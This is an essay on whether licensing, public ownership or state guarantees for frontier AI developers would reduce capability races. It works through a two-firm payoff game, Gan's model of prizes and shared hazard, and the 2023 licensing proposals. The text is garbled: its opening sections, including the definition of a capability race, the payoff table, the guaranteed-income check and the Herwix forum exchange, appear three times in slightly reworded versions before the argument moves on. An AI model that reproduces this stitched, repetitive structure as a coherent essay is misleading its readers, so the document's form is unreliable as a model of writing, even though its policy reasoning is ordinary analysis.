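# Whether licensing or state backing for frontier AI developers reduces capability races

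## What a capability race is, and what status has been proposed for developers

In a capability race, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) speed up work on more capable systems because each fears that a rival will build them first. The competitors are frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for chips, research staff and customers, and each watches the others' release dates. The usual worry is that speed leaves less time to test models and work out how to control them.

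Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some developers have suggested changing the legal status of frontier AI developers through licences (legal permission required to train, use or release certain models), public money or public ownership. Such proposals sometimes include the argument that a developer with a secure position would no longer need to race.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, starts from these statements and points out that each firm may be reluctant to slow down because it expects a rival to press ahead.

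### Why two developers who want to slow down may both speed up

A small game shows how that reasoning works. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how AI language models play an idealised development race, uses a version in which two companies choose each round between a safe move, which gains one step of progress, and an unsafe move, which gains one and a half. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which is split if they tie. Each unsafe move raises a company's chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In any single round, the unsafe move earns more whatever the other company does, because the risk takes effect only at the end.

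For simplicity, suppose that each company picks one speed for the whole race, that only the prize matters, and that going fast carries a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Each pair below gives the companies' expected winnings, with A's first.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A goes fast** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by going fast whether B goes slowly (80 against 50) or fast (40 against 0). B is in the same position, so both go fast and expect 40 each, although each could expect 50 if both went slowly. This happens even though neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risk. If the risk is above 50 per cent, going slowly becomes the better reply to a slow rival, but a company that expects its rival to go fast still goes fast.

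The real case is worse than the game because an accident with a very capable AI system could hurt people who had no part in the decision, whereas a setback in the game hurts only the company that took the risk. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and a fast developer's hazard externality is the part of the danger that it imposes on others and therefore ignores. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that consider society's losses as well as their own find it easier to sustain a slower pace, and both always race under a narrower range of conditions.

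Companies could ease a race by agreeing to slow down, but competition law may stand in the way, since an agreement among rivals to hold back a product resembles a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside the leading developers that working together would bring antitrust scrutiny, and argues that the possibility may deter them even where the fear has no good legal basis. A government that issues licences or buys shares has less reason to worry about competition law, which is part of the appeal of giving developers a licensed or state-backed status.

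### The claim that a secure place ends the race

In its simple form, the claim is that developers compete for chips, staff, customers and early release dates because they could lose their place in the industry if they fall behind. On this view, giving them a fixed status that they keep whether or not they lead in capability would remove their reason to compete.

The numbers in the game allow a first check. Suppose the state guarantees each developer an income of 50, which it forfeits only if it suffers the setback, and the prize stays at 100. Against a slow rival, going fast brings an expected 120 and going slowly brings 100. Against a fast rival, the figures are 80 and 50, so both developers still race despite the guaranteed income. If the prize is cut to 20 and the guarantee stays, going slowly becomes the better choice in both cases, with an expected 60 rather than 56 against a slow rival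 and 50 rather than 48 against a fast one.

The guarantee therefore has to be large compared with what remains to be won. If the risk is 20 per cent, the guarantee must be more than twice the prize for going slowly to be best whatever the rival does. If developers believe the risk is only 5 per cent, it must be more than nine and a half times the prize, because a developer that sees little danger of losing its guaranteed income has little reason to protect it. Cutting the prize to 20 without any guarantee changes nothing in this game, because every figure in the table shrinks in proportion. In practice, speed also costs money, so a smaller prize would discourage some of it. These numbers come from a toy model and are not forecasts, but they suggest that "secure" is too vague for this claim.

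The claim is more often assumed than argued for in detail. One of its plainest statements appears in an internet forum discussion of Alex Herwix's post *Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy*. Herwix proposes "regulated source", a middle way between publishing AI code for everyone and keeping it inside one company. A public regulator would set standards for organisations and for uses of AI, and organisations that met the standards would have to share code and other know-how with one another. The post argues that sharing would make races less likely because anyone acting alone could expect to gain less.

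Herwix went further in the comments, saying that the scheme was meant to avoid race dynamics by taking much of the money out of the contest, and that it would rule out profit maximisation. A reader replied that this hardly differed from nationalising all AI work, since without the profit motive only governments and non-profit bodies would be left. The reader added that government departments can compete much as companies do. Herwix answered that professional bodies, civil society or intergovernmental organisations could help regulate, and that the permitted level of profit could vary by use, but conceded that the proposal was vague.

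I would not want the whole claim to rest on this exchange, and it offers almost no evidence.

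## What a capability race is, and what status has been proposed for developers

A capability race is a competition in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) speed up work on more capable systems because each fears that a rival will build them first. The competitors are frontier developers, which are companies or public bodies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for chips, research staff and customers, and watch one another's release dates. The usual worry is that racing leaves developers less time to test models and work out how to control them.

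Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some frontier AI developers have proposed changing developers' legal status. The proposals include public funding, public ownership and licences, which developers would need in order to train, use or release certain models. Supporters sometimes argue that a developer with a secure position would no longer need to race.

The heads of the leading companies say they would like to go slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, starts from these statements and identifies an obstacle: each firm may reason that if it slows down, a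 rival will press ahead.

### Why two developers who want to slow down may both speed up

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how AI language models play an idealised development race, uses a small game that illustrates this reasoning. In each round, two companies each choose between a safe move, which advances them one step, and an unsafe move, which advances them one and a half. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. Each unsafe move raises the chance of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned. Within any single round, the unsafe move earns more whatever the other company does, because the risk takes effect only at the end.

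To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each company picks one speed for the whole race, only the prize matters, and going fast carries a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. The expected winnings are below, with A's first in each pair.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A goes fast | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by going fast whether B goes slowly (80 against 50) or fast (40 against 0). B is in the same position, so both go fast and expect 40 each, although both would prefer the 50 they would get if both went slowly. This happens even though neither company is mistaken about the risk. If the risk were above 50 per cent, a company would do better by going slowly against a slow rival, but it would still go fast if it expected its rival to go fast.

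The real case is worse than the game because the game's setback hits only the company that took the chance, whereas an accident with a very capable AI system could hurt people who had no part in the decision. A fast developer's hazard externality is the part of the danger that it imposes on others and therefore ignores. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when firms count society's losses as their own, they can more easily sustain a slower pace, and both firms race constantly under a narrower range of conditions.

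AI companies could agree to slow down, but competition law may prevent this, since an agreement among rivals to hold back a product resembles a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the leading developers that working together would bring antitrust scrutiny, and argues that this possibility may deter them even where the fear has no good legal basis. A pace set by a public authority would probably raise fewer antitrust concerns, which is part of the appeal of using developers' legal status to slow a race.

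### The claim that a secure place ends the race

In its simple form, the claim is that developers compete for chips, staff, customers and early release dates because they could lose their place in the industry if they fall behind. On this view, a fixed status that they keep whether or not they lead in capability would remove their reason to compete this way.

As a first check using the game, suppose the state guarantees each developer an income of 50, which the developer forfeits only if it suffers the setback, and the prize stays at 100. Against a slow rival, a developer can then expect 120 from going fast and 100 from going slowly. Against a fast rival, it can expect 80 from going fast and 50 from going slowly. Both developers therefore still race despite the guaranteed income. If the prize is cut to 20 and the guarantee stays the same, going fast brings 56 and going slowly 60 against a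 slow rival, compared with 48 and 50 against a fast one. Going slowly is then the better choice in both cases.

The guarantee has to be large compared with what remains to be won. At a 20 per cent risk, it must exceed twice the prize before going slowly is best whatever the rival does. If developers believe the risk is only 5 per cent, it must exceed nine and a half times the prize, because a developer that sees little danger of losing its guaranteed income has little reason to protect it. Cutting the prize without any guarantee does not change the incentives in this game, because every figure in the table shrinks in proportion. In practice, speed also costs money, so a smaller prize would discourage some of it. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts, but they suggest that the claim needs a more precise term than "secure".

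Writers on AI policy more often assume than argue that licensing or state backing reduces capability races. One of the plainest statements of the claim appears in an internet forum discussion of Alex Herwix's post *Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy*. Herwix proposes "regulated source", a middle way between publishing AI code for everyone and keeping it inside one company. A public regulator would set standards for organisations and for uses of AI, and could require organisations that met the standards to share code and other know-how with one another. Herwix argues that sharing would make races less likely because anyone acting alone could expect to gain less.

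In the comments, Herwix went further, saying the aim was to avoid race dynamics by ruling out profit maximisation and taking much of the money out of the contest. A reader replied that this hardly differed from nationalising all AI work, because removing the profit motive would leave only governments and non-profit bodies, and government departments can compete much as companies do. Herwix answered that professional bodies, civil society or intergovernmental organisations could share in the regulating, and that the permitted level of profit could vary by use, but conceded that the proposal was vague.

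The reader's remark about departments seems to me the stronger half of the objection, because it separates who owns a developer from whether the developer has rivals.

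## What a capability race is, and what status has been proposed for developers

In a capability race, AI developers speed up work on more capable systems because each fears that a rival will build them first. The competitors are frontier developers, meaning companies or public bodies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They compete for chips, research staff and customers, and watch one another's release dates. The usual worry is that speed leaves less time to test models and work out how to control them.

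Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some frontier AI developers have proposed changing the developers' legal status. Proposals include public funding, public ownership and licensing, under which a developer may not train, use or release certain models without legal permission. Supporters sometimes argue that a developer with a secure position would no longer need to race.

The heads of the leading companies say they would like to go slower. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, starts from these statements and identifies an obstacle, which is that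 each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

### Why two developers who want to slow down may both speed up

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how AI language models play an idealised development race, illustrates this reasoning with a simple version of the race. In each round, two companies choose between a safe move, worth one step of progress, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which is split if they tie. Each unsafe move raises a company's chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In any single round, the unsafe move earns more whatever the other company does, because the setback can only happen at the end.

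For simplicity, this example assumes that each company picks one speed for the whole race, that only the prize matters, and that going fast carries a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. The expected winnings are below, with A's first in each pair.

| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A goes fast | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by going fast whether B goes slowly (80 against 50) or fast (40 against 0). The same is true for B, so both go fast and expect 40 each, although each could have expected 50 if both had gone slowly. This happens even though neither company is mistaken about the risk. If the risk is above 50 per cent, a company does better by going slowly when its rival goes slowly, but it still goes fast if it expects its rival to go fast.

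In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. The real case is worse because an accident with a very capable AI system could hurt people who had no part in the decision. The danger that a fast developer imposes on others, and therefore ignores, is called its hazard externality. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that count society's losses as their own can more easily sustain a slower pace, and both firms race constantly under a narrower range of conditions.

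An obvious remedy is for the companies to agree to slow down, but competition law may be an obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to hold back a product looks much like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the leading developers that working together would bring antitrust scrutiny, and argues that the possibility of scrutiny may deter them even where the fear has no good legal basis. A pace set by a public authority would probably raise fewer antitrust concerns, which is part of the appeal of acting through a developer's legal status.

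### The claim that a secure place ends the race

In its simple form, the claim is that developers compete for chips, staff, customers and early release dates because they could lose their place in the industry if they fell behind. On this view, a fixed status that they kept whether or not they led in capability would remove that reason to compete.

As a first check, the state in the game can guarantee each developer an income of 50, which the developer loses only if it suffers the setback. If the prize stays at 100, both developers still race. Against a slow rival, going fast has an expected payoff of 120 and going slowly has one of 100. Against a fast rival, the figures are 80 and 50. If the prize is cut to 20 and the guarantee stays, going slowly becomes the better choice in both cases. Against a slow rival, going fast then yields 56 and going slowly yields 60. Against a fast rival, the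 figures are 48 and 50.

The guarantee therefore has to be large compared with the remaining prize. At a 20 per cent risk, it must exceed twice the prize for going slowly to be the best choice whatever the rival does. If developers believe the risk is only 5 per cent, it must exceed nine and a half times the prize, because a developer that sees little danger of losing its guaranteed income has little reason to slow down to protect it. Cutting the prize without any guarantee doesn't change the best choice in this game, because every figure in the table shrinks in proportion. (In practice speed also costs money, so a smaller prize would discourage some of it.) These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, but they suggest that the claim needs a more precise term than "secure".

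Alex Herwix's internet forum post *Against the Open Source / Closed Source Dichotomy* proposes "regulated source", a middle way between publishing AI code for everyone and keeping it inside one company. A public regulator would set standards for organisations and for uses of AI, and could require the organisations that met its standards to share code and other know-how with one another. The post argues that this sharing would make races less likely by reducing what anyone could expect to gain from acting alone.

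In the comments, Herwix went further, saying the aim was to avoid race dynamics by ruling out profit maximisation and taking much of the money out of the contest. A reader replied that this hardly differed from nationalising all AI work, because without the profit motive only governments and non-profits would remain, and that government departments can compete with each other much as companies do. Herwix answered that professional bodies, civil society or intergovernmental organisations could help regulate, and that the permitted level of profit could vary by use, but conceded that the proposal was vague.

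The remark about departments is probably the stronger half of the objection, since a change of owner does not by itself remove a rival. Herwix did not want to remove rivals either, and hoped for strong competition among approved organisations, with some way of phasing out those that fell short, so approval would not guarantee a lasting place. The exchange contains little evidence beyond one reader's impression that DeepMind seemed content to release few products until OpenAI gave it serious competition.

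### Five kinds of status

Proposals differ widely in how much they would protect a developer's position. The least protective is a licence open to anyone who qualifies. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes requiring a licence to train any model above 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of computing effort). Large data centres and applications built on a licensed model would need separate licences. Applicants would have to present plans for managing risk, including a way to shut down a dangerous system. The proposal sets no limit on the number of licence holders.

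A closed franchise gives licences to a fixed number of developers and bars anyone else from entering. In the debate about AI, this arrangement comes up mainly when critics accuse licensing of creating it. *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024), by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws on the commission's more than three million licences for use of the airwaves. He found that licensing shut out everyone except the chosen, weakened innovation and enriched incumbents by creating "quasi-monopolies", and he expects the same for AI. An advocate of fixed status would have to want some of these effects, because a developer's place is not secure if any newcomer can take it.

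Approval of each model works as it does for medicines. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes a licence to deploy a new model widely, which the developer would get and keep by showing that it meets safety standards. Public-utility regulation, used for electricity and water, gives a company a protected market and in return controls its prices or profits and requires it to serve everyone. Nobody in this literature has worked out such a scheme for frontier AI, though Herwix's limits on profit partly resemble one.

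The most far-reaching proposals are for public ownership or a public guarantee. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. The proposal would not ban private runs, but chip makers could sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or only to it. Companies outside the partnership would build smaller models or work with the partnership's models. Later proposals for government shareholdings fall into the same category.

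| Kind of status | Proposer | What it fixes | What it leaves open to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit open to all who qualify | ControlAI | Minimum safety and security conditions | Entry, prices, capability and release dates, within the conditions |
| Closed franchise | None identified; Brookings warns against it | The number of developers | Customers, quality and capability among the holders |
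| Approval of each model | Anderljung and colleagues | The standard a model must meet before wide release | Who reaches approval first, and everything about the next model |
| Public-utility regulation | None identified; Herwix's profit limits come nearest | The market served, and prices or profits | Costs and quality, and capability unless the regulator limits it |
| Public ownership or guarantee | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | A share in the joint project, and access to chips | Smaller models, products built on the shared ones, and rivalry with other countries |

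Neither an open permit nor model-by-model approval gives a company a fixed status, because it can hold either and still lose its customers to a competitor's better model six months later.

### Licensing the developer or licensing the model

Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. The difference matters for a capability race because approval of a model loses its commercial value when the next model arrives. The developer must then earn its position again, and whoever gains approval first can sell first. A licence held by the company carries over from one model to the next, so only that kind could give a developer the long horizon on which the claim about secure places depends.

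The main argument for regulating companies rather than models is that rules tied to a model's features go out of date (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). This argument is not about capability races. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that improved by using more computation on each question after training. It also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power, which in the United States would probably mean five to ten firms.

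Their test determines which companies must follow the rules, but it doesn't protect any company's position, since any other company that spends enough is covered too. Their example is still relevant to protected status, because if a licence had protected developers' positions based only on the computation used in training, competition could have shifted to computation used after training and continued much as before.

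In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) shows how the two approaches can be combined. For example, Microsoft might hold a licence for the data centres, while OpenAI applies for one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith also allows for a single licence, which a developer would receive before starting development and keep only while meeting its conditions.

### The licensing proposals of 2023, and what followed

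Licensing entered American politics on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do, and Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, 2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar call soon afterwards.

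*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among its 24 authors. It was more cautious about licensing than Altman had been, reserving it for the most dangerous activities and describing it as possibly excessive for the models of that time. It also warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents.

On 8 September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a legislative framework. According to Inside Privacy (2023), companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" would have to register, and an independent body would run the licensing and could audit applicants. WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), interpreted this as restricting work on models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, to companies with a licence. Those companies would have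 to test models for harm before release and disclose any problems that arose afterwards.

Support then declined. Critics feared that licensing would enrich incumbents, and they also doubted that it could bind people who use freely available models. By May 2025 Altman was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his testimony two years earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed while lighter ones, based on published safety plans, became law. In 2026 the White House briefly considered reviewing models before release, but in June it settled on a voluntary scheme.

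Most of these licensing proposals are meant to enforce safety standards, not to end the race. Smith's conditions cover protection against theft, testing for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring after release. He warns that a badly designed system could entrench a few powerful companies, and he does not suggest that entrenchment might make them race less. Anderljung and colleagues come closest to addressing pace when they list avoiding large jumps in capability between generations among the standards that might suit future models. It would therefore be unfair to call licensing a failure for not slowing developers down, and wrong to treat the support it had in 2023 as support for the claim that developers with a secure place would race less.

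A developer's status can affect a race through the prize, the number of rivals and the rules. The prize is the extra value that goes to whoever wins commercial leadership, and it matters less as a developer earns more income that does not depend on winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

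The game roughly shows why the number of developers matters. Four slow developers would share the original prize at 25 each, and one that broke away could expect 80. With two developers, breaking away raises the expected winnings from 50 to 80, which is a smaller temptation. A developer with no rival gets 100 by going slowly and only 80 by going fast. A rule that limits every developer's speed works differently, by removing the fast option for both players. Each then gets the 50 that neither could secure alone, provided that the rule also covers anyone able to overtake them.

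## Removing the reward for finishing first

In the two-company game, a guaranteed income slowed the developers only once it was large compared with the prize. But the game allows only two speeds, so it can't show whether a modest guarantee would slow a race a little. A November 2026 model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, can show smaller effects because each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Gan's paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, contains the best support so far for fixed status, although it doesn't cover licences. In its main scenario, most of the danger goes away once finishing early stops improving a developer's chance of winning the prize.

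### The race in Gan's model

The race starts when AI can do all the work of a machine-learning engineer, and it ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 per cent throughout. If each developer puts 50 per cent into capability research (its research share), the race takes 18 months. Progress speeds up because better models help with the research, so the second half of the distance takes only about three months.

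Danger comes from having a model of a given capability in use and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of it at the ordinary level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. With delay, developers reach each stage knowing more but spend longer exposed to the models they already have. In the main scenario, the added knowledge reduces danger by more than the longer exposure increases it. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only add exposure, and they would have no reason to slow down even under a rule that bound everyone.

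A catastrophe that starts at any one developer destroys every developer's stake. If there is no catastrophe, each developer ends the race with something of value, and one also wins the prize.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for each month of waiting | 0.25% |
| Π | The prize for winning commercial leadership | Three times B |
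| B | What each developer keeps, whoever wins | One third of Π |
| π | The prize as a share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| κ | Contest sensitivity, or how much an early finish improves the odds of winning | 0.075 a month |

If κ were zero, every developer would have an equal chance of the prize, and if it were very large, the first to finish would almost certainly win. At 0.075, a developer that finishes a year before two rivals that tie with each other has a 55 per cent chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three tie.

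### How much safety a month of delay must buy

A developer will accept another month of delay if the added safety is worth what the developer gives up by waiting. Gan measures the added safety by how much the month reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the risk added up over the whole race. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a month that is "worth 1 per cent" lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. The hurdle is the smallest reduction for which the developer will accept the month.

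1. **The cost of speed.** Suppose that finishing a month sooner would add V to the cumulative hazard if every developer did it. One developer's research carries one Nth of the industry's danger, so when it hurries alone the hazard rises by V/N. It counts the damage to its own stake. Its rivals' stakes suffer just as much, but that damage is the hazard externality, and the developer leaves it out.

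2. **The gain from speed.** Finishing a month sooner means receiving the payoff a month sooner, which is worth r. It also improves the odds. With three level developers, a small head start raises the chance of winning at a rate of about 1.7 percentage points a month. The prize is worth 3B and the developer can expect 2B in all (its own B and a one-in-three chance of the prize), so the better odds add 2.5 per cent to its expected payoff. The general formula for this part is κ(N−1)π/N.

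3. **The balance.** The developer stops slowing down when the cost of speed equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle, V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

With the values in the table, the hurdle is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If finishing early did not improve the odds, κ would be zero and the hurdle would be Nr, or 0.75 per cent a month.

Under a common rule, every developer must use the same research share, which Gan sets to maximise their joint payoff. They all finish together, so none can win the prize by being faster. The joint payoff also includes the danger to every developer's stake. Only the loss from waiting is left to weigh against that danger, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25 per cent.

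| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The tiny research shares nearly halt progress at first, but computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months a developer has about 2,900 times as much as it started with, and a tiny fraction of that is enough to finish. For the same reason, halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the finish by only about four months.

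The middle row shows the result when status is fixed. Removing the reward for finishing first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, even though the developers have no agreement and each still ignores the danger it creates for the others.

### What a more secure position would do

No real licence would remove the reward completely. A licence that secured part of a developer's future income would raise B. The paper does not cover this case, so the figures below, which estimate the effect of doubling B, are an extrapolation from its formulas.

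If B doubles and the prize stays the same, the prize falls from a half to a third of everything at stake. Each developer can now expect 3 units instead of 2, so the same improvement in its odds is a smaller fraction of what it would risk. The hurdle drops from about 8.3 to 5.75 per cent a month. Solving the model at that hurdle gives a research share of roughly 15 per cent, a race of about 25 months and a probability of catastrophe of about 59 per cent. If B triples, the prize is a quarter of the total. Gan does report results for that case, with a research share of 8.4 per cent and a 49 per cent probability of catastrophe.

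Partial security slows the race in this model, but it is expensive. Doubling B for three developers adds 3B in total, as much as the whole prize, and each further addition achieves less than the one before. B would have to be 19 times its original size to bring the hurdle down to 1.5 per cent, which is still twice the level without a contest.

Only the ratio of the prize to B affects the developers' choices, so halving the prize slows them exactly as much as doubling B. A government might be able to halve the prize without a subsidy, by capping or taxing the winner's profits. In the two-company game this also needed a guarantee, but here the developers already have B. A government could also weaken the link between finishing early and winning, for instance by reserving some customers for each licence holder so that customers can't all move to whoever releases first. In the model this lowers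 κ. Halving κ lengthens the race to 29 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent, a bigger improvement than doubling B.

The kinds of status discussed in the licensing debate would therefore affect the race through different variables. A public guarantee raises B, a limit on profits lowers Π, and a protected market lowers κ. An open permit would not necessarily change any of them.

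Sharing research could also remove the contest. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and there would be no reward for speed. Each developer's work would also help all developers finish sooner, so a developer would have to weigh the benefit of that progress against all the danger that came with it. The hurdle would then be r, as it is under a common rule. This gives some support to Herwix's idea that approved organisations should have to share their know-how, but only in an ideal form. Gan points out that real releases come late, that developers keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever is public.

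A licence would also presumably bring in income every year, whereas B arrives when the developer finishes the race, so delay postpones B. A licensed developer would therefore lose less by waiting. This correction is small, because discounting and the externality that multiplies it make up only 0.75 points of the hurdle.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Going from the race to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 per cent. Removing the contest alone lowers it to 12 per cent, which achieves 91 per cent of that reduction. This share depends on removing the contest first, so it does not show that the prize causes nine tenths of the problem.

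Suppose instead that each developer first counts all the danger its own research adds, perhaps because liability law makes it pay, but the prize remains. The hurdle falls to 2.75 per cent, research to 3.1 per cent and the probability of catastrophe to 33 per cent. Removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger demands three times as much safety before giving up any private advantage, including better odds of the prize. Neither order is the right one, and across the two, removing the contest closes an average of 65 per cent of the gap. Fixed status therefore has most to offer where other rules make developers bear little of the danger they create.

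The result also depends on how dangerous a full-speed race is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent.

| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | Gap closed if the contest goes first | Gap closed if the contest goes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

When there is less danger to avoid, developers hurry even without a prize. Their research share without the contest is 5.2 per cent in the safer case, compared with 0.33 per cent in the main scenario. Partial security also has less effect in the safer case. Doubling B would lower the racing hurdle from about 1.7 to about 1.4 per cent (again an extrapolation), a much smaller proportional cut than in the main scenario.

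If the probability at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough on their own to push developers past a 50 per cent research share, so they would race just as hard with no prize. That is awkward, because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that the probability for a full-speed race should be higher than one that allows for slower and safer paths. This seems reasonable, but how much higher is a matter of judgement.

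The 75 per cent figure is an illustrative assumption from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group says it is highly uncertain about how fast the final stretch would go and how hard the systems would be to control, and it offers 18 months, 75 per cent and three companies "for the sake of example". Gan also treats them as inputs to a scenario.

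Gan also did not measure how much finishing early helps a developer win customers. The paper assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then sets κ at whatever value makes them choose that share. At that speed, a month of delay is worth 8.3 per cent. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of this, and the paper attributes the rest to the contest. That remainder is large mostly because the assumed race is so fast.

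Fitting the model this way also determines only the product of κ and π. Gan had to assume separately that the prize is half of the total at stake, and the value of a secure income depends on that assumption. If the prize were initially a quarter of the total, doubling B would lower the hurdle to about 5.0 per cent; if it were three quarters, the hurdle would fall to 6.75 per cent.

Some of the other assumptions matter less than one might expect. With κ at its original value, removing the contest first closes 91 or 92 per cent of the gap for any full-speed race lasting between 9 and 36 months. When Gan varies the inputs one at a time, most results stay close to or above 90 per cent, and the lowest is the 69 per cent in the table.

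The simplifications may be a bigger problem. Each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it can't respond when a rival pulls ahead. Earnings from customers during the race don't count towards its payoff. In practice those earnings could slow the race, by giving a developer a reason to use its chips to serve customers instead of doing research, or speed it up, because the best model attracts the most customers. Speed may therefore be rewarded at every release, not just at the end, and a licence that dealt only with the final prize would leave the earlier rewards in place. The common rule reflects only the developers' own stakes, and a rule that also counted harm to the public would probably set an even slower pace.

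### Developers that race for other reasons

The contest in this model is a remainder, so it need not be about money. A developer that wanted to be first for its mission or reputation would behave the same way as one that wanted the money, and the fitted κ would include these non-financial motives. A licence that secured the developer's revenue would not change them.

Suppose half of the prize is commercial and half is the satisfaction of finishing first. Removing the commercial half would then have the same effect as doubling B. The probability of catastrophe would be about 59 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when nothing rewards speed. A guaranteed income might achieve even less, since people who care little about money won't value the guarantee much either.

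Such motives may be strong. The economist Tyler Cowen's *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, largely about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen thinks it is too cynical to say they are motivated by money, which they already have. He thinks they sincerely believe the world would be best served if their own company won. *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, a September 2026 commentary in Down To Earth, attributes similar reasoning to the companies in general: someone will get there anyway, so it is better to arrive first as the responsible one.

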